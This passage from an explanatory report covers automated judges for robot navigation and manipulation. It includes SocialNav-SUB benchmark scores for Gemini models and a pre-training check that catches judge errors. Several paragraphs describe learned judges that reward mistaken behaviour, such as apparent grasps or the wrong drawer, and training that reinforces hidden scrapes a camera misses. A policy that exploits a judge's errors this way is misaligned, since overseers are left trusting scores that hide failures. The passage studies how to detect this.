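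Nobody rated the adjusted runs, so the rise in competence is a prediction by the model that chose the movements. There is some evidence that its predictions match human opinion. The researchers labelled 57 eight-second stretches of earlier runs themselves, and the model's labels matched theirs almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.88) when estimates above 60% counted as competent. With a cut-off of 90%, kappa was only 0.23. But those were ordinary runs, and the drawer experiment showed that an automated judge's ratings can closely match people's on ordinary behaviour and still be too high for some of what training or adjustment produces.

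### Matching human answers about a scene

A causal model with a few variables can't detect whether a guest is waiting for the robot to pass, but a large vision-language model might. *SocialNav-SUB*, a benchmark that Munje, Tang and colleagues presented in 2025, tests how closely such models' answers match people's. It has 4,968 multiple-choice questions about 60 short recordings of robots that people steered through crowds. The questions cover where people are, how they are moving, and whether they and the robot are responding to each other. At least five people answered the questions about each recording, using the same images and maps that the models received.

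The main score, the probability of agreement, is the share of people who gave the same answer as the model, averaged over all questions. If three of five people say that a pedestrian is avoiding the robot and the model gives the same answer, it scores 0.6 on that question.

| | All questions | Positions | Movement | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common human answer | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
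| Hand-written rules | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Average person | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

The first row is the highest possible score, because no other set of answers could agree with more people. People disagreed with each other so often that Gemini 2.0, the best model overall, scored close to the average person. It did about as well as the average person on social questions, but it was much worse at describing movement, which matters a great deal when judging navigation. Simple rules did better overall than any of the models.

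Munje and colleagues tested models that are well over a year old, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a guide to current models. The test also measures agreement with people rather than accuracy, so a model loses marks when it is right and most people are wrong. A model that understands a scene may still be a poor judge of which policy handled it better. BIRD's much newer vision-language judge, for example, differed most from the benchmark on high-scoring policies.

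### What automated judges save, and where they need checking

The practical case for automated judges is strong. The SEAN TOGETHER ratings, fewer than 3,000 in all, took months to collect, and surveys interrupt the encounters they are meant to measure. Training needs far more judgements than that. A person who took 30 seconds to watch and score each of the 5,040 attempts in one drawer training run would need 42 hours, and the researchers trained dozens of policies.

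Automated judges can also be more consistent than human raters. When Luo and colleagues had Robometer score 32 stored runs again on a second installation, every score was identical, whereas BIRD's human raters repeated their completion scores only 84% of the time. This consistency is an advantage for ranking but has a drawback for training, because random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of runs, while a consistent error rewards the same wrong behaviour every time.

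Automation can reproduce the errors of the people whose judgements it learns from, as when the model behind the gripper learned to reward what people mistook for a grasp. It can also add errors, as with the arm that failed despite accurate rankings and the judge that ignored which drawer the instruction named. The causal model may have done both, since it learned from ratings that depended heavily on visible progress and ignored walls, which the followers could see.

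A small amount of human grading before training can catch some of these problems. Luo and colleagues suggest running the starting policy a few hundred times and labelling each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or some other failure. If the automated judge scores the wrong-object failures above the runs they compete with, training will probably make them more common. This test predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The test took 120 to 512 runs per study, few enough for a person to label from video.

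A hotel could do the same with hidden scrapes, but the people who label the runs would need a better view than the automated judge. If they used the same lobby camera, they would label a scrape as a clean crossing, and the check would not reveal the error. The hotel would also need to repeat the check after training, because a policy can learn behaviour that it never showed at the start. Even if none of 120 crossings includes a scrape, the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, which is enough for training to reinforce the behaviour.
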